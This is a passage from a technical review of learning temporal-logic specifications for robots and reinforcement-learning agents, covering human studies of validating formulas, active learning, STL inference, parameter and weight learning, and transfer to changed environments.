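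Some participants also struggled to satisfy the specifications. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. In the group with feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 runs.

One participant described a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the target in time. Validation requires this kind of search for a bad run. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants would do better than experts in formal methods.

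### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

The two experiments differed in ways that affect the scores:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 62 | 43 of 55 |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The averages are 12 and 15 points above random guessing, so most of the gap between them could come from the different numbers of possible answers in the two experiments. A participant who recognised that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason got no credit in the first experiment and would have been marked correct in the second.

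Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, judging by how quickly they answered or by the runs they drew. The researchers separately analysed another four who had thought aloud during the task. The remaining participants were therefore more persistent, but their specifications were longer.

The second experiment did not clearly show the same bias towards approval. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. Their confidence again did not predict whether their answers were right.

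### How people misread temporal logic

Some errors come from misunderstanding the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied these errors in students taking a logic course and in researchers who had used LTL before. A first survey of 90 students supplied many of the questions for three further surveys. In those, people translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula.

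| Group | Errors from formula to English | Errors from English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for people who only need to read a learned one. But the formulas were very short, and even the researchers misread about one in seven.

People had particular trouble with "until". In LTL, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually, so the LTL version of the drying rule also requires the robot to dry off. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought "A until B" could hold even if B never happened. Others wrongly believed that A has to become false when B becomes true. People also applied conditions at the wrong step or, especially when writing formulas, left out an "always". Without it, a formula such as "if red, then green" applies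 only to the first step of the run.

A mistake about "eventually" is harder to spot. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on at exactly one step, which need not be the first. One researcher wrote

eventually (red and next (always not red)).

This looks right if "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. But it can refer to any time. Suppose the light is on at steps 2 and 4 and off at every other step. At step 4, the light is on and stays off afterwards, so the run satisfies the formula even though the light came on twice. A correct version is

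(not red) until (red and next (always not red)).

Now the light must be off at every step before the one that satisfies the second part. Step 2 doesn't satisfy it because the light comes on again later, and step 4 is too late because the light was on at step 2. So the formula rejects the run.

Several other researchers and at least 15 students made the same assumption about "eventually". People who read formulas learned by an algorithm may make it too, although the algorithm's output doesn't depend on it. If the algorithm returned the first formula, a reader with this misconception would approve it.

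Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about particular runs. People were more accurate than in the capture-the-flag experiment, partly because they had only two possible answers and had studied LTL. But they were again worse at recognising a mismatch than a match.

### What the experiments leave open

Neither validation experiment had a comparison group that read a reward function, so the low scores do not show whether specifications are easier or harder to check than learned rewards. Participants might have done no better if asked whether every agent trained on the reward "charger 10, lava −1" would avoid lava.

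The researchers also made the specifications themselves instead of learning them from demonstrations. A learned formula may be harder to read, with stray conditions and thresholds such as 1.69. It may also lack a clause, such as one about an obstacle the robot must avoid, and readers can easily overlook the omission.

However, the participants had only a short introduction and a single session. An engineer who works with the same robot every day would know its usual failures and might notice a missing rule at once. They would also have more reason to be careful, since a mistake could damage equipment or hurt somebody. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods don't usually practise checking specifications by hand, and suggest training in auditing might be more useful.

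The task was also demanding, as Hurley and colleagues acknowledge, because participants had to consider every possible run. Somebody who wants only a rough idea of what an agent is doing may find a formula useful without being able to validate it. But the task was easier in other ways, because the games had small grids, opponents that never moved and an exact definition of winning, all of which real tasks lack.

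### Breaking formulas into parts

One response to these results is to write formulas that are easier to follow. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a long formula into levels. Suppose robots have to deliver item a, then items b and c in either order. The top level is

eventually (A and eventually B and eventually C),

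where A, B and C stand for the three deliveries. A lower level defines each delivery, for example A as "eventually (pick up a and eventually put a down)". A reader can check the order at the top without looking at how each delivery works. The automata for the hierarchical version have 8 states in total, compared with 17 for the ordinary formula.

In an online study, Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with a background in science or engineering and gave them a short introduction to the logic. Participants then saw formulas for block-sorting tasks and chose the matching description from four options. They were right 86.3% of the time with hierarchical formulas and 65.0% with ordinary ones, and took an average of 47 seconds with hierarchical formulas and 78 with ordinary ones. They also preferred the hierarchical version in 73% of ratings.

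These figures exclude five people with low accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that they didn't understand temporal logic. But the study was meant to measure how well people understand the formulas, so the results describe only readers who did fairly well. The two versions of each task were also not logically equivalent, so some of the advantage may come from a difference in content.

Matching a formula to a description tests whether readers understand the formula. The right answer is among the options, and readers don't have to think of a run in which the formula goes wrong. A clearer layout may also help with validation, but the study did not measure that.

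### Translating formulas into plain language

Another response is to replace the formula with ordinary language, but the text format in the capture-the-flag experiment did this without improving accuracy. Readers who know what the symbols mean still have to find the losing plan.

A literal translation can also preserve a misunderstanding. "Red until green" becomes "red is on until green is on", and a reader who thinks the formula allows green never to come on will read the English the same way. A fuller translation could add "and green must come on at some point". Siu and colleagues tested only a symbol-by-symbol translation, so an explanation that spells out the consequences might work better.

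Most tools turn a person's description into a formula, which helps people write specifications but not check them. Tumova and colleagues mention systems that translate structured English or input from a graphical interface into temporal logic. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a language model to translate English into STL. They give examples of errors by a small fine-tuned model, LLaMA 3-8B. One description required a signal to remain below 0.3 for a period, but the model wrote "eventually" instead of "always". Another said that a car should brake if it is in reverse and its radar detects an obstacle, but the model left out the condition that the car is in reverse.

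To reduce such errors, Fang and colleagues have a language model translate each generated formula back into English. A program then scores how similar the result is to the original description, and the score becomes part of the translator's reward. A person could also compare the two texts. Neither comparison is possible for a formula learned from demonstrations alone, because it has no original description.

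### Searching for revealing examples

A computer can also look for the bad runs that people miss. Hurley and colleagues propose, but did not test, showing people a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the specification (their robustness is close to zero). If the rule is "always below 5.55", a car in such a run might pass a crossing at a speed of 5.5. A person who thinks this is too fast can tell that the threshold is wrong without reading the formula.

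However, checking only the runs with low robustness can miss mistakes. In the cup example, a robot could stay far from the kitchen until step 15 and enter it at step 18, and this run could satisfy the formula by a large margin. A program could search for such runs if somebody had written down the intended rule, but then nobody would need to learn a specification.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* gets around this by comparing candidate formulas with each other. The person never has to read one. The method works as follows:

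1. The person labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels and takes one of the shortest as its current guess.
3. It picks another formula from the list and searches for a run that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such run, the formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the second one without asking anything.
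4. Otherwise, the person labels the run. The program discards every formula that disagrees with the label. If that includes its current guess, the other formula becomes the new guess.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can no longer distinguish its guess from any remaining formula.

In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. At one point, the program's guess is "every pickup is followed by a later delivery". It compares this with the stricter correct rule and finds a run that only the guess accepts, "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user only has to say that the run is unacceptable. The program found the full rule after 20 labels, or 16 when the user also hinted that a delivery should follow each pickup.

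The researchers tested the method with a simulated teacher on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the program could ask about any sequence of events, and for the other 16 it could ask only about runs possible in one of four small environments. Each test started with ten runs. When the program compared its guess with all the remaining formulas, it identified the target in all 180 tests. It needed an average of 16.2 labels in total with unrestricted sequences and 12.5 in the environments. The number of labels grew slowly with the size of the formula, even though the largest searches generated up to 5.1 million candidates.

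The choice of runs strongly affects whether errors are found. In another version, the program compared its guess with only three other formulas in each round and sometimes stopped with the wrong one. In the environments, 60 randomly generated runs exposed 3 of the 135 errors, and 300 runs exposed 21. Watching an agent behave normally can therefore leave a wrong formula undetected for a long time.

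The program can also ask general questions, such as whether something required is missing or whether events happen in the wrong order. Correct answers reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Wrong answers did little harm when the program used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. When it used them to restrict the search, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of tests.

The method could also check a formula learned from demonstrations, using the demonstrations as the first acceptable runs. This fits the experiments' findings about people, because a person judges one run at a time and the computer looks for the awkward cases. But no people took part in the tests, and the simulated teacher never made a mistake. A single wrong label would permanently remove the correct formula from the list. The researchers leave a study with human users and unreliable labels to future work.

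The program also needs a limit on formula size. In the tests, this limit was always one more than the true size, which a real user wouldn't know. For a target formula of size seven, raising the limit by one more increased the running time from about 8 seconds to 70 and the memory needed to 3.4 gigabytes.

Even a perfect teacher can determine the rule only for the environment in which the questions arise. In the environment tests, the program returned the target formula in 30 of 80 cases. In the other 50, it returned a different formula that agreed with the target on every run possible in that environment. In the taxi environment, for example, no run can distinguish "deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver the passenger", because every delivery requires a pickup. If the passenger started in the taxi, an immediate delivery would satisfy the first rule but not the second.

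## Adapting a specification by changing its parameters

A person who cannot vouch for a whole formula may still know that one of its numbers has to change, just as a driver can follow a lower speed limit at roadworks without reconsidering the other rules of driving. Advocates hope that learned specifications can be adapted in this way, through a cycle in which an algorithm learns a formula, a person reads it and changes a number, the agent retrains, and somebody checks the new behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control*, went through this cycle in a simulated street. The experimental details given here come from the 2024 preprint. The published version has a new title and an additional author, Daniela Rus, but its abstract describes the same method.

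### Training a formula and a policy against each other

The method trains two neural networks in turn. The inference network represents an STL formula that a person can read after training. For each run, it computes the robustness ρ, the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. Each run also has a label ℓ, which is +1 if the run was labelled acceptable and −1 if it was labelled unacceptable. The network classifies a run correctly when ℓρ is positive. Training adjusts the formula to reduce the number of misclassified runs and favours simple formulas.

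The policy network controls the agent. Training keeps the formula fixed and adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of ρ over random starting positions and recorded behaviour of the surroundings. The method uses known equations for how the agent moves, so it can calculate directly how a small change to the policy would alter the robustness, instead of relying on the usual trial and error.

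If the inference network were trained only on acceptable runs, it could learn a formula that allows everything. Liu and colleagues therefore use the policy's own runs as negative examples, starting with runs from a randomly initialized policy. The inference network finds a formula that separates these runs from the expert's, the policy learns to satisfy that formula, and its new runs join the negative examples. The cycle stops when the inference network can no longer separate the two groups perfectly.

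Runs are labeled negative because the policy produced them, even though some may be acceptable by the end of training. The formula can therefore pick up any regular difference between the expert and a partly trained policy, including habits of the expert that nobody meant as rules. This matters for editing because a person who changes a learned number needs to know what it stands for.

### Reading the crossing formula

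In the street simulation, the agent's car drives towards an unmarked pedestrian crossing in fog. Another car ahead in the next lane blocks its view of the crossing. The lead car brakes for pedestrians, so the agent has to infer from that car's behaviour whether somebody is crossing.

The researchers generated 800 runs of 57 time steps in the driving simulator Carla, 200 for each combination of pedestrian or no pedestrian and acceptable or unacceptable driving. In the unacceptable runs, the agent's car stopped for nobody or failed to slow down for a pedestrian. After three rounds of training, the formula accepted a run if it met every condition in at least one of these columns:

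| | Lead car keeps going | Lead car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's speed | Above 2.35 throughout 45–47 | Below 2.94 at some moment in 42–55 |
| Agent's speed | Above 1.31 throughout 20–57 | Below 0.01 at some moment in 20–57 |
| Agent's speed | Below 5.55 throughout 24–46 | Below 5.55 throughout 24–46 |

The left column means that if the lead car doesn't stop, the agent shouldn't stop either. The right column means that if the lead car brakes, the agent must come to a full stop.

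The limit of 5.55 came from the policy's own mistakes. After the first round, the agent drove so fast that when there was a pedestrian, it stopped far beyond the lead car. No run in the original data did this, so the first formula did not forbid it. Adding these runs to the negative examples introduced the limit into the formula. The limit serves to prevent overshooting, though it looks like a speed limit for the road.

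The formula also mentions only speeds, although the data included both cars' positions. When the lead car stops, a run in which the agent halts briefly at time 25 and then drives over the crossing at time 50 therefore satisfies every condition in the right column. The final policy did stop for the pedestrian in the Carla run that the researchers illustrate, but the formula doesn't require it to stop in the right place.

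### Cutting the speed limit from 10 to 4

Before the last step of the cycle, the researchers joined a rule of their own to the learned formula:

always[0,57] (speed ≤ 10 and speed > −1).

The researchers later changed the 10 in this rule to a 4 to represent roadworks. Both cars exceed 4 in the recorded runs, so no demonstration shows how to drive under the new limit. The researchers report that the retrained policy obeyed the new limit and the old rules. They call the retraining "fine-tuning" in the abstract, but in describing the experiment they say only that they retrained the network. It would be useful to know how much training the old policy saved.

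A person had written the edited number, so the experiment shows that people can add a hand-written rule to a learned one and change the hand-written rule later. It does not show that they can edit the learned numbers. Reading the learned limit of 5.55 as the speed limit and changing it to 4 would have been a mistake, because the agent could still have driven at up to 10 before time 24 and after time 46.

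This was also an easy edit, because any run that satisfied the old formula can be made to satisfy the new one by capping its speed at 4. The agent still stays above 1.31 where it has to, stays below 5.55 and stops where it stopped before. The policy only has to find one of these slower runs.

A larger change to the same number would cause a conflict. Suppose the new speed limit is 1. When the lead car keeps going, the agent must now stay at or below 1 and also above 1.31, which is impossible. A policy that maximises robustness would settle at 1.155, missing both limits by 0.155, and users could not tell why from the training procedure. A program could detect this conflict before training by checking whether any run can satisfy the formula.

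The evidence for the successful edit is a plot of sample runs with and without a pedestrian. The plot shows positions over time, so readers have to judge speeds from the slopes. The researchers do not report a violation rate (the share of runs that break the true rule at least once) or compare the edit with a simpler fix, such as a speed limiter on the old policy.

### If the crossing moved

A new position for the crossing would be a harder test, because it would affect numbers that the algorithm learned. In the recorded runs, the lead car always met exactly one of the two conditions on its speed. This depends on the timing. If it brakes earlier or later, the formula can ask for the wrong thing:

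| Lead car | What the formula asks of the agent |
|---|---|
| Slows to below 2.35 by time 47 and stops | Stop at some moment in 20–57 |
| Keeps its speed until time 50, then stops | Either stop or keep going |
| Keeps its speed until time 60, then stops | Keep going at least until time 57 |
| Stops at time 30, then drives at full speed from time 40 | Keep going throughout 20–57 |

In the second row, the lead car meets both conditions because it is fast throughout 45–47 and slow by 55. The agent may then satisfy the left column by driving on, even though the lead car has stopped for a pedestrian. In the last row, the lead car has waited for the pedestrian and moved off again before the period in which the formula checks its speed. The agent then cannot stop at all without violating the formula.

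Suppose the crossing is farther away, so both cars reach it 10 steps later. The windows for the lead car's speed have to move from 45–47 to 55–57 and from 42–55 to 52–65. The windows for keeping going and for stopping have to end at 67 instead of 57, and the limit of 5.55 has to last until 56 in both columns. The hand-written rule also has to last until 67, and the simulation has to run for 10 more steps. This one change to the street requires nine changes to the formula, and a person has to work out the delay from the distance and the cars' speeds.

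A real speed limit could cause the same problem without moving the crossing, because it would apply to the lead car too. Suppose the lead car normally averages a speed of 5 and reaches the crossing at time 45, after travelling 225 units. At a speed of 4, the same distance would take just over 56 steps, and the formula would treat it as a car that keeps going. The experiment did not test this, because the edited clause limited only the agent's speed.

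No single set of parameter values makes the formula work for crossings at every distance. That would take a rule such as "whenever the lead car brakes for the crossing, stop before the crossing and wait until the lead car moves off", which needs a different template because it responds to events instead of clock times.

### An obstacle that the formula leaves out

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot, using 300 demonstrations and no negative ones. In each demonstration, the robot went to region A or region B, then to region C, and avoided an obstacle throughout. The learning algorithm received four distances at each of 20 time steps: from the robot to the centres of A, B, C and the obstacle. After four rounds, it returned

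(eventually[2,14] (distance to A < 1.5) or eventually[4,12] (distance to B < 0.86)) and eventually[12,20] (distance to C < 0.69).

The learned formula omits the obstacle, although every demonstration avoided it. The method favours simple formulas, and the shorter formula already separated the demonstrations from the policy's runs. An obstacle clause would have helped only if some of the policy's runs had visited the right regions at the right times and also hit the obstacle.

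The omission did no harm in the original room, where the final policy completed the task and always went via B, whatever its starting position. But if the obstacle moved onto the route from B to C, a run straight through it would still satisfy the formula. Retraining would not help, because hitting the obstacle would not lower the robustness. Editing the formula's numbers would not help either, because all nine concern A, B and C.

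A person would have to notice that the obstacle was missing and add a clause such as "always[0,20] (distance to the obstacle > 1)", with a radius that fits the obstacle. Innes and Ramamoorthy use this kind of addition in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*. An expert first demonstrates a movement and then states further requirements in LTL. Their system converts the formula into a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce, and learns a movement that satisfies the formula while staying close to the demonstration. They argue that demonstrations alone are often not enough, especially when a safety requirement is missing from them. The wheeled robot example shows that a requirement can also be missing from the learned specification when every demonstration meets it.

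Other changes to the room would call for different kinds of edit:

| Change | What the robot's formula needs |
|---|---|
| A moves a short way | No edit, if the distance is measured to A's new centre |
| C moves farther away | A later end to the window for C |
| The robot moves at half its speed | Longer windows for all three regions |
| The robot must visit both A and B | "And" in place of "or" |
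| A second obstacle appears | A new distance measurement and a new clause |

The first row needs no edit because the labelling function handles the change. Adapting to the robot's speed is more complicated because the formula doesn't directly state that A must come before C. It enforces this order mainly by giving A an earlier window. If the speed varied between runs, the windows would have to cover both fast and slow robots, for example 2–28 for A and 12–40 for C. The formula would then accept a run that reaches C at time 12 and A at time 28, in the wrong order.

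### Learning the numbers from labelled runs

All these edits require a person to know the new value. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) uses an algorithm to find the values instead. A person provides a template, such as "never move faster than c", along with 10 safe runs and 10 unsafe ones. The algorithm chooses values for the template's parameters, trains a policy under the completed formula and shows 50 of the policy's runs to an expert, who labels each as safe or unsafe. The algorithm then adds the labeled runs to the dataset and chooses new values. It stops when enough of the policy's runs are safe.

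To compare values, the algorithm calculates

error = ½ × (share of safe runs rejected + share of unsafe runs accepted).

Calculating the two shares separately prevents many safe runs from hiding mistakes on a few unsafe ones. The error stays the same while a threshold moves between two runs and jumps when it passes one, so the algorithm cannot follow a slope to the best value. It instead uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the error from the values tried so far. The model predicts the error for untried values and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm next tries the values with the largest expected improvement.

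The policy receives a reward for doing the task and a penalty for each step that violates the formula. The weight of the penalty increases as long as the policy keeps violating the formula.

Yifru and Baheri tested this on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot circles quickly between two walls whose positions it doesn't know. In the second, it drives to a series of goals among eight circular hazards. In the third, a two-dimensional model of a running cheetah has an unknown speed limit. The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode at the end of training:

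| Task | Rounds of labels | Runs misclassified by the learned rule | Violations without a rule | Violations with the true rule | Violations with the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 9 | 2.5% | 390.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Hazards | 17 | 5.3% | 48.8 | 4.9 | 24.3 |
| Speed limit | 6 | 0% | 957.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The learned speed limit was 3.35, and the true one was 3.21. The learned rule still classified every test run correctly, so no run had a top speed between the two limits. Labeled runs determine a threshold more precisely when they include values close to it on both sides. An agent that later ran at 3.3 would satisfy the learned rule but break the true one.

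The algorithm placed the left wall at −0.93 instead of −1.20, which takes away some of the robot's room, and the right wall at 1.06 instead of 1.00, which lets the robot go slightly too far. The second error is worse for safety, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

Yifru and Baheri conclude that their method performs much like training with the true rule. That is fair for the speed limit but less so for the hazards, where the learned rule led to about five times as many violations. The algorithm had to find 16 coordinates for the hazards, and it placed one hazard 0.03 from its true centre and another 0.60 away. Each hazard has a radius of 0.4, so the misplaced circle covers about 14% of the real one, and the robot could drive over the middle of the real hazard without violating the learned formula. The researchers also stopped training on the hazard task once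 75% of the runs were safe, but required 90% on the other two tasks.

Each of the three tasks took about 320 to 870 labels, including those for the 20 initial runs. A program labelled the runs by checking them against the true rule, so the experiments do not show how the method performs when a human expert makes mistakes. Yifru and Baheri add that the method does not guarantee a safe policy.

The walls and speed limit stayed the same after training. The same procedure could adapt a formula to a change in either, but someone would have to discard the old labels, since a run that was safe before the walls moved may now cross one. The method learned only thresholds and positions, so it could not have shifted the time windows in the crossing formula. The template also fixed the number of hazards at eight, so if a ninth appeared, the algorithm could cover it only by moving one of the eight circles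 and leaving another hazard unmarked.

### Finding boundaries from efficient demonstrations

Unsafe runs help locate a limit because they show behavior that crosses it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson get similar information from successful demonstrations by assuming the demonstrator is also trying to keep some quantity low, such as path length. Their method, in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), learns both the structure of an LTL formula and the boundaries of the regions its predicates refer to.

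Suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (10, 0) along two straight lines that meet at (5, 3). If we know only that the run was acceptable, there may be an obstacle anywhere below the path, or no obstacle at all. But if the demonstrator wanted a short path, something must have prevented a lower one, and the path probably touches the obstacle's edge at (5, 3).

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard tool of optimisation, turn this reasoning into equations. Let c be the cost of a path, and let the requirement be that g is at most 0, with g = 0 when the path touches the boundary. For the best path, there must be a number λ of at least 0 such that

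∇c + λ∇g = 0 and λg = 0,

where ∇ stands for the direction and rate of the steepest increase. The first equation means that any small change that would lower the cost would also push the path over the boundary. The second means that a boundary the path doesn't touch has no effect. The algorithm looks for region boundaries that make these equations hold for the demonstrations. To find the logical structure, it proposes a formula, searches for a counterexample that shows the formula to be wrong, and uses the counterexample to choose the next one.

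The method works with imperfect demonstrations and an inexact cost function, but its results depend on correctly assuming what the demonstrator wanted. If a cautious person always keeps one metre away from obstacles, an algorithm that assumes they want the shortest path will infer obstacles that are one metre too large, though this error is on the safe side. The method has proven guarantees about how conservative its recovered regions are. Chou and colleagues applied it to a robot arm with seven joints and to a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

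Chou and colleagues separate the formula from the details of movement because learned rewards can transfer poorly, for example from one storage area to another. A formula such as "fetch the box, then go to the shelf, and never enter the loading zone" can stay the same while the coordinates of the box, shelf and zone change. These coordinates are much easier to edit than the windows of the crossing formula because a person can measure each location.

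### Learning weights from preferences

Sometimes the environment stays the same and the user's wishes change. One person may want a delivery robot to keep well clear of obstacles, while another would rather it arrived early. Both want it to obey the same rules. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, leave the formula's thresholds and windows alone and learn a positive weight for each clause and moment. For "A and B", the weighted robustness is

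min(w₁ × robustness of A, w₂ × robustness of B).

Take three runs, where A is "stay clear of the obstacle" and B is "arrive on time":

| Run | Margin for A | Margin for B | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Quick | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reckless | −0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Raising the second weight, which applies to punctuality, from 1 to 4 ranks the careful run above the quick one. The higher weight makes the careful run's small punctuality margin count for more, so the punctuality clause no longer determines its score. The weights are therefore less intuitive than a label such as "importance" suggests.

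The reckless run violates the formula by hitting the obstacle, and no positive weights can make its score positive. A run that violates the formula always scores below one that satisfies it, so a user who preferred the reckless run could not teach the robot to prefer it. The wheeled robot's learned formula omits the obstacle, so it would not provide this protection against collisions, whatever the weights.

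The algorithm searches for weights that put as many pairs of runs as possible in the order the user prefers. Multiplying unknown weights makes this search slow, so Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the products into sums that a standard solver can handle. Because logarithms require positive numbers, the algorithm first removes the parts of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the final score. These parts cannot affect the score, whatever the weights are.

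In a simulation, a robot had to visit one of two regions within 10 seconds and a third within the next 10, without entering an unsafe area. The researchers grouped ten runs into five pairs and made up three sets of preferences for one run over the other in each pair. The second set reversed one preference from the first, and the third reversed all five. Each set produced a visibly different route, even though the first two differed in only one preference. The researchers did not test whether users liked the resulting routes.

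They also used results from Formula 1 races at Monza to learn a scoring rule that would rank drivers. They trained on the races from 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested on the race from 2025. The formula had clauses about starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car in front. For comparison, they took the best of 10,000 random choices of weights and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Accuracy is the share of pairs of drivers in the right order:

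| Formula and drivers | Learned weights, training races | Learned weights, 2025 race | Random search, 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, finishers only | 92.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Full formula, all drivers | 85.3% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| No lap-time clause, finishers only | 93.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| No lap-time clause, all drivers | 90.2% | 64.7% | 78.9% |

The learned weights always did better than random search on the training races, but they did clearly better on the new race only once. In the last row, they fitted the training races well but did much worse than random search on the new one. The researchers attribute this to overfitting and suggest a more representative formula or a stronger penalty on large weights.

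They also read the weights as a guide to what wins races. When the data included only drivers who finished, starting position ranked first and lap times second. When it included all drivers, lap times ranked first and starting position third. Because the ranking depends on which drivers are included, a team would need to be careful about basing its strategy on it. The formula rules out very little. For example, one clause requires a starting position of 20 or better, which every car in a field of 20 meets. Nearly all the useful information was in the weights, and the formula served as a way to calculate a score.

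Weights cannot express every preference. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, take the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four runs with these values:

| Run | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Four runs can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. The paper lists seven rankings that some choice of weights can produce, but the correct number is six. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. When the weight on y is larger, run 1 beats run 4 and run 2 beats run 3. When the weight on x is larger, both results are reversed. The paper's list wrongly includes two rankings that reverse only one of these results. So a user who prefers run 1 to run 4 and run 3 to run 2 cannot express both preferences with the weights, even though all four runs satisfy the formula.

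Writing the formula twice, as "(x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)", makes all 24 rankings possible. The repetition adds weights and allows a different part of the formula to determine each run's score. The two versions are logically equivalent, so someone tidying up the formula would naturally delete the duplicate. This could change which acceptable runs the robot prefers, even though the same runs would remain acceptable.

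For the robot task with the two regions, the researchers tried to confirm that changing the weights could produce every ranking of 12 similar routes. Their test did not confirm this, though it can fail even when every ranking is possible. The same formula can rank at least 45 runs in any order if the runs are chosen to suit it, but the robot may not be able to drive those runs.

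## Carrying a learned specification into a changed environment

Editing a formula by hand depends on someone noticing that it no longer fits. Nobody has to edit a formula that states the rule in terms that still apply after the environment changes. Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether learned formulas can do this. They used a program to learn formulas in one set of simulated environments, then kept each formula unchanged, including its thresholds, and trained a new policy under it in every changed environment.

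### Learning the rule and the policy in turn

Their method, ILCL (inverse logic-constraint learning), starts with a reward that people have written for the task, such as one for getting closer to a goal. It has to learn the rule that the experts obeyed while pursuing that reward. Two steps alternate:

1. A genetic search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the runs of earlier policies violate as often as possible.
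2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can under that formula. The new policy's runs join the earlier ones, and the search starts again.

Suppose the experts always avoid red regions and stay out of blue ones until they have reached green. An unrestricted policy heads straight for the goal through red, so the search finds "always far from red". The next policy goes around red but enters blue before reaching green, so the next formula must also restrict when the agent can enter blue.

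The search scores each formula by the share of the policies' runs that violate it. A formula scores zero if any demonstration violates it, and long formulas lose points. The first generation is made up of simple formulas, such as "always A", "A until B" and "A release B", and random extensions of them. ("A release B" means B must hold up to and including the first step at which A holds, or throughout if A never does.) The search then recombines and mutates these formulas, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's does, and an optimiser finds the best thresholds for each candidate. Unlike Yifru and Baheri's method, ILCL needs no template.

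ILCL trains the policy on the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. Because a violation may become certain only at the end of a run, ILCL spreads the violation's cost evenly over the run's steps. A multiplier, adjusted during training, weights this cost against the reward. After the last round, ILCL returns the formula whose policy acts most like the experts.

Because the policies are optimized for reward, they mostly break rules that limit it. The search can therefore miss a rule if breaking it would not increase any policy's reward, much as Liu and colleagues' method missed the wheeled robot's obstacle.

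### Four tasks and their changed versions

Cho and colleagues used two navigation tasks, a wiping task and a peg task, all simulated:

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Change in the test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Workspace 1.5 times larger; regions differ in number, size and position |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | As above |
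| Wiping | Press a roller on the ground between two points, and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy ground |
| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg against the hole once it has tilted far enough, and against the gripper's jaw until it is fully in | 100 | Hole tilted by 45° or 90° either way, after training within 10° |

The test runs were also longer in three of the tasks, with 50 steps instead of 25 for navigation and 60 instead of 30 for the peg.

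The researchers repeated the learning with different random seeds, which gave ten formulas for each navigation task and five each for the wiping and peg tasks. They then trained a policy for each formula in each new environment, using ten environments for each navigation task and four for each of the other two. They ran each policy 1,000 times, for a total of 100,000 test runs per navigation task and 20,000 each for wiping and the peg.

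### How often the policies broke the true rule

The comparison included five other methods. Three (ICRL, TCL and MTICL) learn a numerical constraint on the current state and action. The other two (Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL) are forms of inverse reinforcement learning that divide behaviour into sub-policies.

In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its highest rate was 32.5%, on the first navigation task. In the new environments, it again had the lowest rates, while those of the other methods all exceeded 85.9%, except for Hier-AIRL's on the wiping task. In that case, the roller often got stuck at the starting point and earned little reward.

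A stuck roller can satisfy the wiping formula by staying at the starting point and never touching the ground. The formula requires the roller to avoid contact until it is near the starting point, and then to stay near that point until it begins to press. The second requirement uses the "release" operator, which does not require that pressing ever begin.

ILCL did much worse on the peg, where 63.3% of the test runs broke the true rule. One of the two reasons Cho and colleagues give is that a run counts as a violation even if it breaks the rule slightly at a single step, and the average violation was small. For example, a policy with an independent 1.7% chance of a violation at each step would break the rule in about 40% of 30-step runs and 64% of 60-step runs. Doubling the length of the runs could therefore have raised the rate considerably even if the policy was no more likely to break the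 rule at each step.

Their other explanation for the failures is the training method, which weighs a penalty for violating the formula against the reward, so a policy can violate the formula when doing so brings enough extra reward. If this is right, many of the failures came from policies that also violated the learned formula, and the formula itself may have been nearly correct.

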